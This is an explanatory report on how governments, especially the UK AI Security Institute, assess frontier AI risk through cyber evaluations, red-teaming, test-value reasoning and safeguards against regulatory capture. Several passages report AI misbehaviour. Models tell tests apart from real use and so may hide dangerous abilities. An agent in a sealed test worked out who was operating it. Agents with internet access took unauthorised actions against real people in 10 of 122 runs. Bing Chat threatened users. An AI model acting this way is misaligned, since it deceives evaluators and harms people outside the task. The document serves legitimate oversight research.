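# Government capacity to assess and manage AI risk: skills, institutions and evidence

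## What a government must be able to do to assess AI risk

Government capacity to assess AI risk is a state's ability to find out what advanced AI systems can do, judge what harm they might cause, and get that judgement to people who can act on it. It is one kind of institutional capacity, which means the staff, money, legal authority, access to information and working routines that let a public body do its job. The first state bodies with this task date from 2023. Bodies that test advanced AI and advise the state on its risks are generally called AI safety institutes, though their official names vary.

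The main concern is the frontier model, a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level available at the time. One such model can draft a letter, write software, analyse an image and operate a computer. A small number of developers, most of them in the United States and China, build these models. More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and projects that the largest training runs will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027 if costs keep growing about 3.5-fold a year. Almost nobody outside the industry can afford to rebuild a model to check its developer's results. Unless the developer has released the model for anyone to download, a government that wants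 to examine it must ask the developer for access.

Bengio and colleagues sort the AI harms that worry governments into three groups. Malicious use is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, including fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions cause harm without anyone intending it. They range from systems inventing facts or writing faulty code to the extreme case of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks come from widespread use, even where each system works as designed, and include lost jobs and a weakening of people's ability to make their own choices. Harms from AI-generated media are well documented, while much of the case about future dangers rests on laboratory studies, modelling and theory. Assessing these risks also requires different kinds of expertise,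 since someone who can test a model's hacking skills has no special insight into the labour market.

### The steps of risk management

AI risk management means identifying possible harms from AI, estimating their likelihood and severity, choosing a response, and checking whether it worked. Bengio and colleagues describe it as a cycle with four components.

Risk identification comes first. In threat modelling, for instance, analysts map how a harm could come about, such as how a criminal might use a model to break into a company's network. Analysis and evaluation then establish how large the risk is and whether it is acceptable. The main tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. Red-teaming is a less structured form in which experts act as adversaries and adapt their attacks to the system. Mitigation can mean limiting who may use the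 model, monitoring its use, or relying on an "if-then commitment", in which a developer promises certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of ability. Governance settles who is responsible for each of these tasks and for checking whether the mitigation worked. It also includes incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

Companies do most of the risk assessment for frontier models. Twelve of them published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, each with its own thresholds. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating, before a model is released, its developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. Pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body evaluates a model before its developer releases it, could be part of such a mechanism.

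### From the test bench to the minister's desk

In April 2026, British officials had to assess whether a new AI model made serious cyberattacks easier. The American company Anthropic announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April, and two ministers sent business leaders an open letter about it on 15 April.

Testers first need access to the model. In Britain they work at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), states that the government designed its information sharing with companies to be voluntary. Testers need more than an ordinary customer's account, because commercial models carry safeguards against requests for help with hacking. A tester with such an account mostly measures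 the safeguards and learns little about what the model could do for somebody who got round them. In its latest cyber tests, reported in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI ran OpenAI's models with those safeguards switched off.

Access to a model is of little use without people who can build tests and interpret the results. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test run by the AI Security Institute (AISI). In "capture-the-flag" challenges, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. These challenges test skills in isolation, but a real attack chains dozens of steps together, so AISI also used a simulated company network. A full takeover of the network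 requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

Three successes in ten attempts are enough to show that the model can succeed, but they are statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The test may understate the danger, since performance was still rising when the model reached its computing budget. It may also overstate the danger, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it had access to the network, but AISI could not say whether well-defended systems would withstand an attack.

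Test results alone do not show whether a model makes attacks easier. That also depends on who will get hold of the model, what attackers can already do without it, and how well their usual targets defend themselves. Some of this information is secret, which is why the UK government argued in 2023 that only governments can run evaluations touching national security. A government therefore needs a body with a mandate to combine test results with threat intelligence. AISI's mandate has limits. It is not a regulator, does not certify any system as safe, and has no responsibility for release decisions.

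A government must also be able to communicate its assessment quickly without losing the qualifications. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, told businesses that AISI had found the model "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any it had assessed before (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *AI cyber threats*). A week later Ofcom, the communications regulator, passed the finding on to operators of essential services, but described the model as "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities. Both descriptions have some basis in the test, because the single-skill results continued a trend while the network results were a jump. But a board that received both letters could fairly wonder how worried to be. The ministers also left out AISI's caveat about undefended networks.

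Finally, a government needs the authority to act. The letter from Kendall and Jarvis asked boards to discuss cyber risk, asked firms to obtain a government-backed security certificate, and pointed them to a free warning service from the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. The letter required none of this, and it contained no measure aimed at the model or its developer. A bill to strengthen protection of critical services was still before Parliament. The government took the same approach in December 2026, when AISI reported on a harder simulated network. GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into it in all 12 runs, and the cyber security centre told organisations to reassess their resilience at once, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

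### What developers know and governments do not

At every point on that route, officials depended on a company. AI developers know much more about their systems than the governments overseeing them, a condition researchers call information asymmetry. Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems came up and how it did on internal tests, and they often have stronger models in-house than any they sell. Secrecy can hide bad practice, though Bengio and colleagues grant that some of it has good reasons, such as protecting trade secrets and keeping models secure.

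Officials cannot plan around a model's possible dangers if they hear of them only when a company decides to disclose them. In August 2026 OpenAI chose to disclose that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the level of hacking ability it labels "Critical". By the company's definition, a model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help.

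Governments do have one information advantage over AI developers. Jarvis told a cyber security conference that the state holds classified threat intelligence that industry cannot replicate (UK government, 2026). A developer may know precisely what its model can do but have a poor idea of who intends to misuse it.

Even complete openness would leave much unknown, because tests before deployment do not reliably predict what happens afterwards, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the evaluation gap. Models can score well by using shortcuts, and it has become more common for them to distinguish tests from real use, which may hide dangerous abilities. Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at AISI, points out in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that other risks appear only once companies and agencies use a system.

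Governments must choose between acting early on weak evidence and waiting for strong evidence that may come too late, which Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Acting early may entrench rules that do not work or do harm, while waiting may leave the public exposed. The speed of AI development makes the choice harder. Kendall and Jarvis cited an AISI assessment that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. They did not say in what unit, so the figure deserves some caution. If it is right, capabilities would grow 64-fold during the two years a law might take to pass, compared with eightfold at the old rate. The April letter illustrates one way out of the dilemma. The ministers recommended the same precautions that protect against ordinary hackers, which would have been worth taking even if the alarm had proved false.

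### Using AI and judging it

People use "AI capacity in government" for two different abilities. One is using AI well inside the state, which includes buying it, fitting it into public services and training staff to work with it. The other is judging the risks that AI poses to society, including risks from systems the state will never buy. A tax office with an excellent chatbot may have nobody who can judge whether a new model helps people build weapons, and AISI's testers might lack the skills to redesign a benefits form.

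*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) covers both the ability to judge AI and the ability to use it. Its signatories promised to develop "relevant public sector capability" alongside tools for safety testing, which concerns the ability to judge. For developing countries, they spoke of "AI capacity building" in support of sustainable growth, which is mostly about the ability to use. A country could receive plenty of help with using AI and still be no better able to assess a frontier model.

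Using AI in government and managing its risks overlap in places. A department that lets an AI system influence welfare decisions has to manage that system's risks, and GovInsider reports that AI already shapes such decisions, often before anyone has explicitly approved its role. Both tasks also need scarce technical staff. Wallich lists the obstacles to hiring them in Britain: public-sector pay, rigid promotion structures, and security clearance that can shut out experts without a long history of UK residence. Still, the British government found the tasks different enough to separate. Its Frontier AI Taskforce began with both, but in November 2023 safety research and evaluation went to the new AI Safety Institute, while the search for uses of AI in public services stayed with the ministry, as Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*.

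### The Bletchley Park summit

The first global AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, prompted that split. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union backed the summit's declaration, including the United States, China, India, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. They named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern and accepted that frontier AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

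On the second day of the summit, governments and leading companies agreed that states should have a part in testing models before and after release. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that until then only the developers had tested new models for safety, and that they should not "mark their own homework" (UK government, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, 2023). In the same document, Australia's deputy prime minister said voluntary commitments would not mean much without more accountability. The summit also commissioned the scientific assessment that became Bengio's report.

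Two institutes came out of that week. The British institute's mission was to minimise "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The US government announced its institute at the summit (NIST, 2023) and housed it in NIST, the federal agency for standards and measurement. The U.S. Department of Commerce asked it to develop standards for testing AI models and authenticating AI-generated content, and to provide places where researchers could test for emerging risks (*Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2023). So from the start the British institute put testing and research first, while the American one leaned towards standards.

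### Kinds of evidence

The evidence on whether such bodies work, and on what would help governments that have none, is of very mixed quality. Theory can identify the parts of capacity and show which decision follows from which assumptions, but it can't show whether any real office has those parts. Case studies of institutions fill some of that gap by showing what a body achieved with a given budget and powers, and sometimes at which step the process failed. However, they can't show what would have happened without the body. For example, nobody can observe what letter the ministers would have written in April 2026 if AISI had not existed.

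Audits and surveys measure how many skilled people governments have and how many posts are vacant. Auditors can check documents, whereas surveys often record what officials think of their own skills. Controlled experiments provide the best evidence on cause and effect, because researchers randomly assign officials to receive information or training and compare the decisions they make afterwards. However, those decisions are often hypothetical, and the follow-up is often short.

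Records of training courses, exercises and roundtables (moderated meetings, often closed, in which officials and experts discuss a policy question) are plentiful but provide weak evidence. The training that Wallich and a colleague developed has reached more than 400 civil servants, which is good evidence of demand but does not show whether any of them later made a better decision. Country indexes cover far more of the world than any other source, but they count what is easy to count, such as published strategies and laws. In emerging economies, meaning low- and middle-income countries, field reports are often the only way to learn whether anyone carries those strategies out, but each report covers one place and reflects the perspective of whoever was there.

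## Theory: what capacity consists of and how to decide on incomplete evidence

### Three sets of skills at three levels

Many scholars of public administration use a framework that Xun Wu, M. Ramesh and Michael Howlett published in 2015. It defines policy capacity as the skills and resources a government needs to do its policy work. Analytical skills let officials find out what is happening and what effect a policy would have. Operational skills let them carry out a decision with the staff and money they have. Political skills let them win and keep support for a policy. An individual, an organisation or the whole system around it can have or lack each type of skill, which gives nine combinations. The table gives examples of each from AI.

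| | Individual official | Organisation | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical | A tester knows how little three successes in ten attempts prove | A testing unit has its own simulated networks and enough computing power to run them | Universities train evaluators, and outside laboratories can repeat a government test |
| Operational | A manager can negotiate access to a model and finish the tests before its release | The unit can pay engineers enough to keep them and clear them for secret work quickly | The testing unit, the cyber agency and the regulators know which of them acts first |
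| Political | An adviser can brief a minister in five minutes without dropping the caveats | The head of the unit can reach ministers, who back the unit when a company complains | Parliament, courts and the public trust the findings enough to accept a costly restriction |

Strength in one cell does not make up for weakness in another. AISI had skilled testers in April 2026, yet ministers and Ofcom still described its results differently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes three ways an evaluation of dangerous capabilities can fail: the capability goes undetected, people misunderstand its significance, or other priorities override an accurate result. Hiring better testers helps with the first problem and perhaps the second, but it does not stop a minister who understands the result from deciding that the investment matters more.

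The framework is a checklist without a scale, and nobody has established how much a strong cell adds to overall capacity. *Mapping scientific research on policy capacity*, a review of the field, found that scholars define and measure capacity inconsistently. Two studies can therefore both report that a country's "capacity" has grown, even though one counted trained officials and the other counted agencies.

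Gen and Wright (2015), in *Policy capacity is necessary but not sufficient*, raise a deeper objection. Writing about health reform, they argue that the idea of policy capacity assumes a rational process in which experts identify the best option and the state carries it out, whereas politics can dominate real decisions. Wu, Ramesh and Howlett can reply that political skills fill a third of their table. But that answers only part of the objection, because Gen and Wright also want public engagement, so that policies have the support of the people they are meant to serve. An agency could be very good at persuading ministers without ever asking the public how much risk it will accept.

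### Adaptive risk management

The nine cells describe what a government has, but not how an official should decide this month about a technology that may be quite different next year. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes a procedure for ministries, courts, regulators and other large public bodies. It starts from scenarios by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, in which AI progress up to 2030 slows, continues at its present rate or speeds up. The OECD says current evidence cannot rule out any of these, so Xavier proposes six layers of arrangements that would work in all three.

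To illustrate Xavier's layers, we can apply them to a hypothetical benefits agency that wants a model to draft decisions on disability claims.

1. Capability intelligence. Agency staff keep track of what current models can do, including how long they can work unaided and which tools they can operate. They learn, say, that the next version will be able to edit case files as well as draft letters.
2. Risk tiering. The agency classifies each use by the type of risk, the sensitivity of the sector and how easily it can reverse an error. Wrongly stopping a payment scores badly, since a claimant may lose a home before anyone corrects the mistake.
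3. Conditional controls. Managers decide in advance what will trigger stricter rules. If more than 2% of sampled drafts contain an error that would change the outcome, for example, caseworkers go back to writing decisions themselves until an independent reviewer has looked at the system.
4. Defence in depth. The agency assumes that any single safeguard may fail, so it combines several, such as access limits, logs, human review, adversarial testing and incident reports.
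5. Sociotechnical implementation. Managers redesign the work around the model. They settle who answers for a decision, who may override the draft and how a claimant can contest it.
6. Learning and revision. Every three or six months the agency reviews incidents, near misses, model updates and its dependence on the supplier, and changes the other layers accordingly.

The proposal is sensible, but there is no evidence yet that it works. Xavier calls it a synthesis of official reports and published research and says he has not tested it. It has some foreseeable difficulties. Someone must take the measurement that sets off an automatic trigger, which again requires analytical skill. The agency can suspend the model only if it still has enough caseworkers to do without it. Half-yearly reviews may also be too slow. If frontier capabilities really double every four months, as AISI estimated, they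 nearly triple between reviews. Xavier could fairly answer that the conditional controls exist to cover that interval.

### Does a rule need proof of harm?

Xavier tells institutions to act on the best available evidence, state their uncertainties and revise. This advice doesn't settle how good the evidence must be before a government may impose obligations on a company, which is the evidence dilemma in practice. Californians debated this question in 2024, when their legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the most powerful models. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and asked for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

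Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants no new rules until people understand AI's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that it makes no sense to estimate the probability of catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (a hypothetical AI as versatile as a person), because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects these statements and several like them.

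The case for waiting to regulate is serious. Regulation can miss its aim or do more harm than good. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) traces calls for restraint to cases where people disagree about a rule's objective or lack an empirical basis for it. A bad rule may also be hard to remove once companies and officials have organised their work around it.

Casper and his co-authors answer that the existing evidence is not a fair sample. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company patched it but never published a report on what had gone wrong, so outside researchers could not learn from the episode. Some harms are also harder to measure. Training a model not to insult a group is fairly easy, but detecting subtler prejudice in the associations it makes is much harder. A good record can also mislead. Nine successful launches helped engineers discount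 the warnings before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986. And much of the research comes from companies that regulation would affect, or from academics they have funded. If officials act only on harms already demonstrated, they will neglect those that nobody had the access or incentive to study.

Casper and colleagues also compare the demand for proof with the tobacco industry's delaying tactics, quoting a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison is limited because the evidence against smoking was already strong by 1965 (the US Surgeon General had set it out the year before), whereas for some AI risks there is little evidence either way. The incentive is still relevant to AI, since an industry that benefits from delay will ask for more research whether or not the research is needed.

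Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is a distinction between two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, while process regulation limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a duty to print nutrition facts is process. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, since these produce the missing information. They list 15 process goals, including registering frontier models with the government, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15. Britain had fully adopted only one, by creating an institute to study frontier AI, and had imposed none of the duties on developers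 that would supply the institute with information.

Developers may object that 15 sets of paperwork are a burden. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest companies have already promised to do the most expensive items, such as risk assessments. This is convincing for OpenAI or Google DeepMind but less so for a small firm. Lawmakers can spare small firms by applying the rules only above a certain cost or amount of computing power. Casper and colleagues defend such thresholds for process rules because a mistake only means extra paperwork for some company. But Xavier notes that a growing share of progress comes from refining models after their main training run and letting them compute for longer when they answer. A threshold based only on training will miss some of that progress.

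Another objection is that reporting duties lead to bans. Casper and colleagues respond that bans would follow only if somebody found the reports persuasive, and that a democracy should not need protection from its own information. A company might still worry that officials will misread an alarming report, but that is a reason to train officials better rather than to withhold the report.

The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Casper and colleagues count Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors among their opponents. The group's 2024 article asks for a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policy. Casper and colleagues call the article's milestones unworkably vague and point out that five of its authors had undisclosed industry ties. Yet the article also calls for a registry, red-teaming and incident reporting, although it gives regulators no definite role in them. Much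 of the dispute is therefore about whether a legal duty to register a model or report an accident counts as highly committal. There seems little reason to think it does, since the government can repeal the duty later and keep what it has learned.

Others make producing evidence a central aim of policy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts modelling, simulations, adversarial testing and historical experience as evidence alongside observed harm, and treats transparency as the way to get more of it. On this view, governments should encourage tests before release, track harms afterwards and protect outside researchers. Researchers need protection because when they trick a model into misbehaving to measure how easily criminals could do it, they often break the developer's terms of service and risk a ban or a lawsuit.

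A government could keep gathering evidence indefinitely. Conditional controls like Xavier's partly address this problem, because people who disagree about whether a danger will appear can still agree on what to do if it does. These controls also require officials to ask which decision the result of any proposed test could change.

### What a test is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous and the government does nothing, it will cause harm worth 100. Restricting it costs 5, whether or not it is dangerous, and prevents all of the harm. The expected harm from doing nothing is 10, so without further information the government should restrict the model. At these values, restriction is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger exceeds 5%.

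Now suppose the government has a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and raises a false alarm on 10% of safe ones. Of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. The test flags 80 dangerous models and 90 safe ones, and restricting those 170 causes a loss of 850. The 20 dangerous models it misses cause a loss of 2,000. The total loss is 2,850, or 2.85 per model, which is 2.15 less than without the test. A pass is reliable enough to act on, because only 20 of the 830 models that pass (2.4%) are dangerous.

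If the test catches only half of the dangerous models, 50 of them pass along with 810 safe ones. A model that passes then has a 5.8% chance of being dangerous, which is still above the 5% threshold. The government should therefore restrict the model whatever the test result, so the test does not affect the decision.

| Share of dangerous models caught | Risk after a clear result | Average cost if officials obey the test | Average cost of the best policy |
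|---|---|---|---|
| No test | – | – | 5.00 |
| 50% | 5.8% | 5.70 | 5.00 (restrict regardless) |
| 80% | 2.4% | 2.85 | 2.85 |
| 90% | 1.2% | 1.90 | 1.90 |

A government that trusts the weak test and releases every model that passes loses 5.70 per model, more than it would have lost with no test. The break-even point is a catch rate of about 57%. Below that rate, the government would decide just as well without its testers, laboratory and published results. The value of this part of capacity therefore depends on the quality of the testing, so an observer can learn very little from the existence of a testing body.

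The result depends on what the government would do without a test. A government that would restrict models by default benefits only if the test is good enough to justify lifting the restriction. If it would leave them alone, it can benefit even from a test that detects danger only some of the time. For example, if the chance of danger is 2% instead of 10%, the best policy without a test is to leave models alone, at an average loss of 2. Even the weak test then helps, because an alarm raises the estimated risk to about 9%, which justifies a restriction and lowers the average loss to 1.54.

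Narayanan and Kapoor would object, correctly, that nobody knows that the risk is 10%. But officials only need to know whether it is above or below 5%, and they take a position on that whenever they restrict a model or leave it alone. The example also assumes, optimistically, that a restriction prevents all of the harm. If it prevented only half, it would be justified only if the risk were above 10%.

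*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the general rule that a government should allow a model when the odds that it is dangerous are no higher than the harm from an unnecessary restriction divided by the extra harm from failing to restrict a dangerous model. In the example, these harms are 5 and 95, so the threshold is 1 to 19. The odds start at 1 to 9, so a clear result has to cut them by a factor of at least 2.1. A clear result from the 80% test cuts them by a factor of 4.5, but one from the 50% test cuts them by only 1.8, which is not enough to allow the model.

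To use this rule, testers must know their catch rate. They can measure it by running the test on a reference model known to have the dangerous ability, which Kaur calls a positive control. She writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the resulting rate, and that nobody can weigh a clear result without it. Even a measured rate may be too optimistic, because a new model that recognises the test may behave better than the reference model did.

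Rare harms are even harder to detect. If a model gives a harmful answer to 1 in 100 prompts, it has only a 0.5% chance of getting through 520 prompts (the size of AdvBench, a widely used public test) without a failure. If it does so once in 1,000 prompts, it will pass 59% of the time. Kaur calculates how many prompts a regulator would need to distinguish a model with a given harm rate from one with half that rate, if the regulator starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay. At a rate of 1 in 100, the regulator needs 915 prompts without a failure, and at 1 in 10,000 it needs more than 92,000. Adding more fixed prompts is an inefficient way to get this evidence. If a skilled attacker would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, one failed attack provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts without a failure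 at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. These success rates are illustrative, but they suggest that a government with limited money should hire better attackers before it buys longer lists of prompts.

All of this assumes that somebody acts on the result. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a firm that evaluated its AI agents throughout a five-month deployment. The firm received findings every two weeks but changed the live system only three times. It seems to have lacked the capacity to fix problems more than it lacked information, although the record would look the same if it had chosen to bundle many changes into a few releases. Governments can also be unable to act on what they learn. In the example, a state without the power to restrict anything gets no value from even a perfect test, unless the developer holds back or the likely victims protect themselves because of the result.

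### Closeness and capture

A high catch rate depends partly on the developer. An institute like AISI relies on voluntary cooperation for access, so it has a reason not to annoy the companies it examines.

The general danger is regulatory capture. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define it as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. By this definition, a bad policy that industry did not influence is not capture, and neither is lobbying that leads to a good policy. In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 account, established firms seek strict rules that keep competitors out. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in early 2024 with AI policy experts, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Most feared that industry would instead obtain weak rules or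 none. Most also thought that capture had not yet happened in the United States.

Companies can capture regulators without bribing them. The experts mentioned agenda-setting most often, in 15 of the 17 interviews. Nine mentioned companies managing the information that reaches officials, and seven mentioned cultural capture through status, in which officials defer to people whose standing impresses them. Jobs in industry can also influence officials. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who became a shareholder in and adviser to the AI company Mistral. The paper found 249 instances of capture mechanisms in 100 news articles. These show that the mechanisms vary, but the sample may be skewed because journalists write about influence when it looks suspicious, and Birhane and colleagues say they did not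 measure how much capture occurs.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) concludes that public comments alone give little support to a popular version of the theory, in which companies capture regulators by flooding them with technical material. If companies did this, their comments should be full of such material. The study examined 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. But citations don't measure influence, and companies can also reach officials through lobbying, the press and testimony to Congress.

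Sceptics of regulation also cite the risk of capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who rush to protect the public from AI may hand the rules to the industry, because it knows more than they do. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that a central regulator would also attract teachers, doctors, lawyers and other groups whose incomes AI threatens. These are fair warnings about how to design a regulator but weaker arguments against having one, since leaving safety to the developers gives them the influence they would have gained through capture. Private bodies that certify AI can be captured too, and Wei and colleagues list private regulators among the channels through which companies can influence policy indirectly.

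Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation as inevitable and desirable, because regulators need what companies know. Keeping industry at a distance is therefore no solution. The worked example illustrates the trade-off between access and independence. Suppose an independent tester with an ordinary customer's account catches 50% of dangerous models, and a tester on good terms with developers catches 80%. The independent tester's work is worth nothing to the cautious government, and the well-connected tester's is worth 2.15 per model. If the well-connected tester plays down one alarm in four to keep its access, the value of its work falls to 0.36. If it plays down slightly more than three in ten, the government would do better to ignore it and restrict every model.

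So access is worth having, but a fairly small loss of candour among testers can cancel the benefit. A legal right to test would remove their reason to soften unwelcome findings, since a company could no longer retaliate by withdrawing its cooperation. Kaur proposes that testers register their harm categories and decision criteria before they begin, which would make it harder to quietly drop a warning. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise inside government and civil society, so that officials depend less on company experts. But many people with that expertise work for the companies or hope to. Barring government testers from taking industry jobs afterwards protects their independence, though it also makes them harder to recruit.

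## Case study: the UK AI Security Institute

AISI resembles the well-connected tester in the worked example. Companies let it test models before release, it employs people who could earn far more in industry, and its directors can write directly to the prime minister. But it has no legal right to access the models it tests, and in September 2026 it temporarily lost access to new models.

### A start-up inside a ministry

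The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled them saying that AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace that surprised even them. So companies that build frontier models helped persuade the government that it needed to watch such models more closely. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed might call this agenda-setting, although here it led to more scrutiny of the companies rather than less.

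In April 2023 the government promised £100 million for the taskforce that became AISI that November. The institute is still part of a ministry. It has an advisory board, but no Act of Parliament created it, so ministers can change its remit without asking Parliament. When the government renamed it in 2025 to emphasise security, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote to Parliament that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. This was a statement of intent that a later minister could drop.

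The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that by mid-2026 it had £66 million per financial year, plus priority access to publicly funded computing worth more than £1.5 billion. Congress allowed AISI's American counterpart up to $10 million in its first year. AISI's budget would not pay for the development of one leading model, but testing a model is far cheaper than building it. The November 2026 Budget added £500 million to the £200 million in the previous Spending Review, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). AISI will get only part of the new money, which also has to pay for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

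The institute has more than 100 technical staff. Ordinary civil service pay would not attract many of them, so AISI tops it up. It has advertised senior research posts at up to about £145,000, more than half of it a special allowance for technical skills. AI companies have advertised research posts in London at well over £200,000, not counting shares. The Civil Service Commission, which enforces the rule that departments hire on merit through open competition, also approved a special hiring route for AISI, because a good engineer will often have accepted another offer by the time an ordinary civil service competition ends.

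AISI describes itself as "like a startup in the government". Its senior staff have included Jade Leung, a former head of governance at OpenAI; former team leaders from OpenAI and Google DeepMind; and the former chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ. In May 2026 Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, so test results could reach Downing Street quickly. Such close ties to industry worry people who study capture, but a government that hired no one from the leading companies would struggle to find people who know how those companies work.

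AISI has shown that a ministry can hire AI specialists. It is unclear which part of the arrangement made the difference, because the money, the hiring route, the early start and the backing of successive prime ministers all came together. AISI also has an unusually large pool of specialists to recruit from in London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters and its American rivals have offices. Another government could copy the pay scale and the hiring route and still find few people to hire.

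### What AISI produces

AISI is best known for testing models before their release, sometimes jointly with institutes abroad. Besides models' hacking abilities, it studies how well safeguards prevent misuse, whether models behave as their developers intend, and whether they could copy themselves or evade human control. It also examines how AI might influence people's opinions. It can award more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers, which builds some capacity elsewhere.

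AISI has made much of its testing software public. Inspect, which it released in 2024, is an open-source tool for writing and running evaluations. An Inspect test has three parts: a dataset of tasks; a solver, which determines how the model works on them, including which tools it may use and how many attempts it gets; and a scorer, which marks the result. In a capture-the-flag challenge, for instance, the solver lets the model operate a computer, and the scorer checks whether the model has found the hidden text. Inspect also logs every step, so a reviewer can see whether a model failed because the task was too hard or because a tool broke.

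With this common format, a small institute abroad does not have to write the software from scratch, and other researchers can rerun published tests to look for mistakes. However, Inspect does not provide access to unreleased models, and AISI has good reason to keep its most sensitive tasks secret.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* pools results from many tests, which helps ministers see trends they could easily miss when reading about one model at a time. The first edition, from December 2025, reported that models could complete half of apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. AISI's testers had also found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined, although this took much longer with some newer models. AISI chooses which tasks to include, so the trends may not hold for other kinds of work.

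Some studies by the AI Security Institute (AISI) concern the tests themselves. In one, published in April 2026, researchers put an AI agent (a model that can take actions on a computer) in a sealed test environment. Despite their precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed part of AISI's research timeline, which makes good behaviour in a test harder to trust.

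Testing can also cause harm. On 28 July 2026 the security team at the AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a cyber test. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the testers had given several models access to the open internet and turned off some safety filters. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The security team contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and, to its credit, AISI published an account only a week later. But AISI's containment had failed in those 10 runs, and a state that wants to test dangerous models needs good containment as well as good testers.

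### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026 AISI published the results of Zero Energy, its hardest cyber test so far. The test is a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which a model has to plan and carry out an attack by itself. It represents the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the American security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design.

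The network that Mythos Preview took over in April was weakly defended, and its builders had left a route for the model to find. Zero Energy had no such route, followed many standard defensive practices, and kept its office, management and research systems separate. AISI told the models to gain administrative control of the research systems and gave them no further help.

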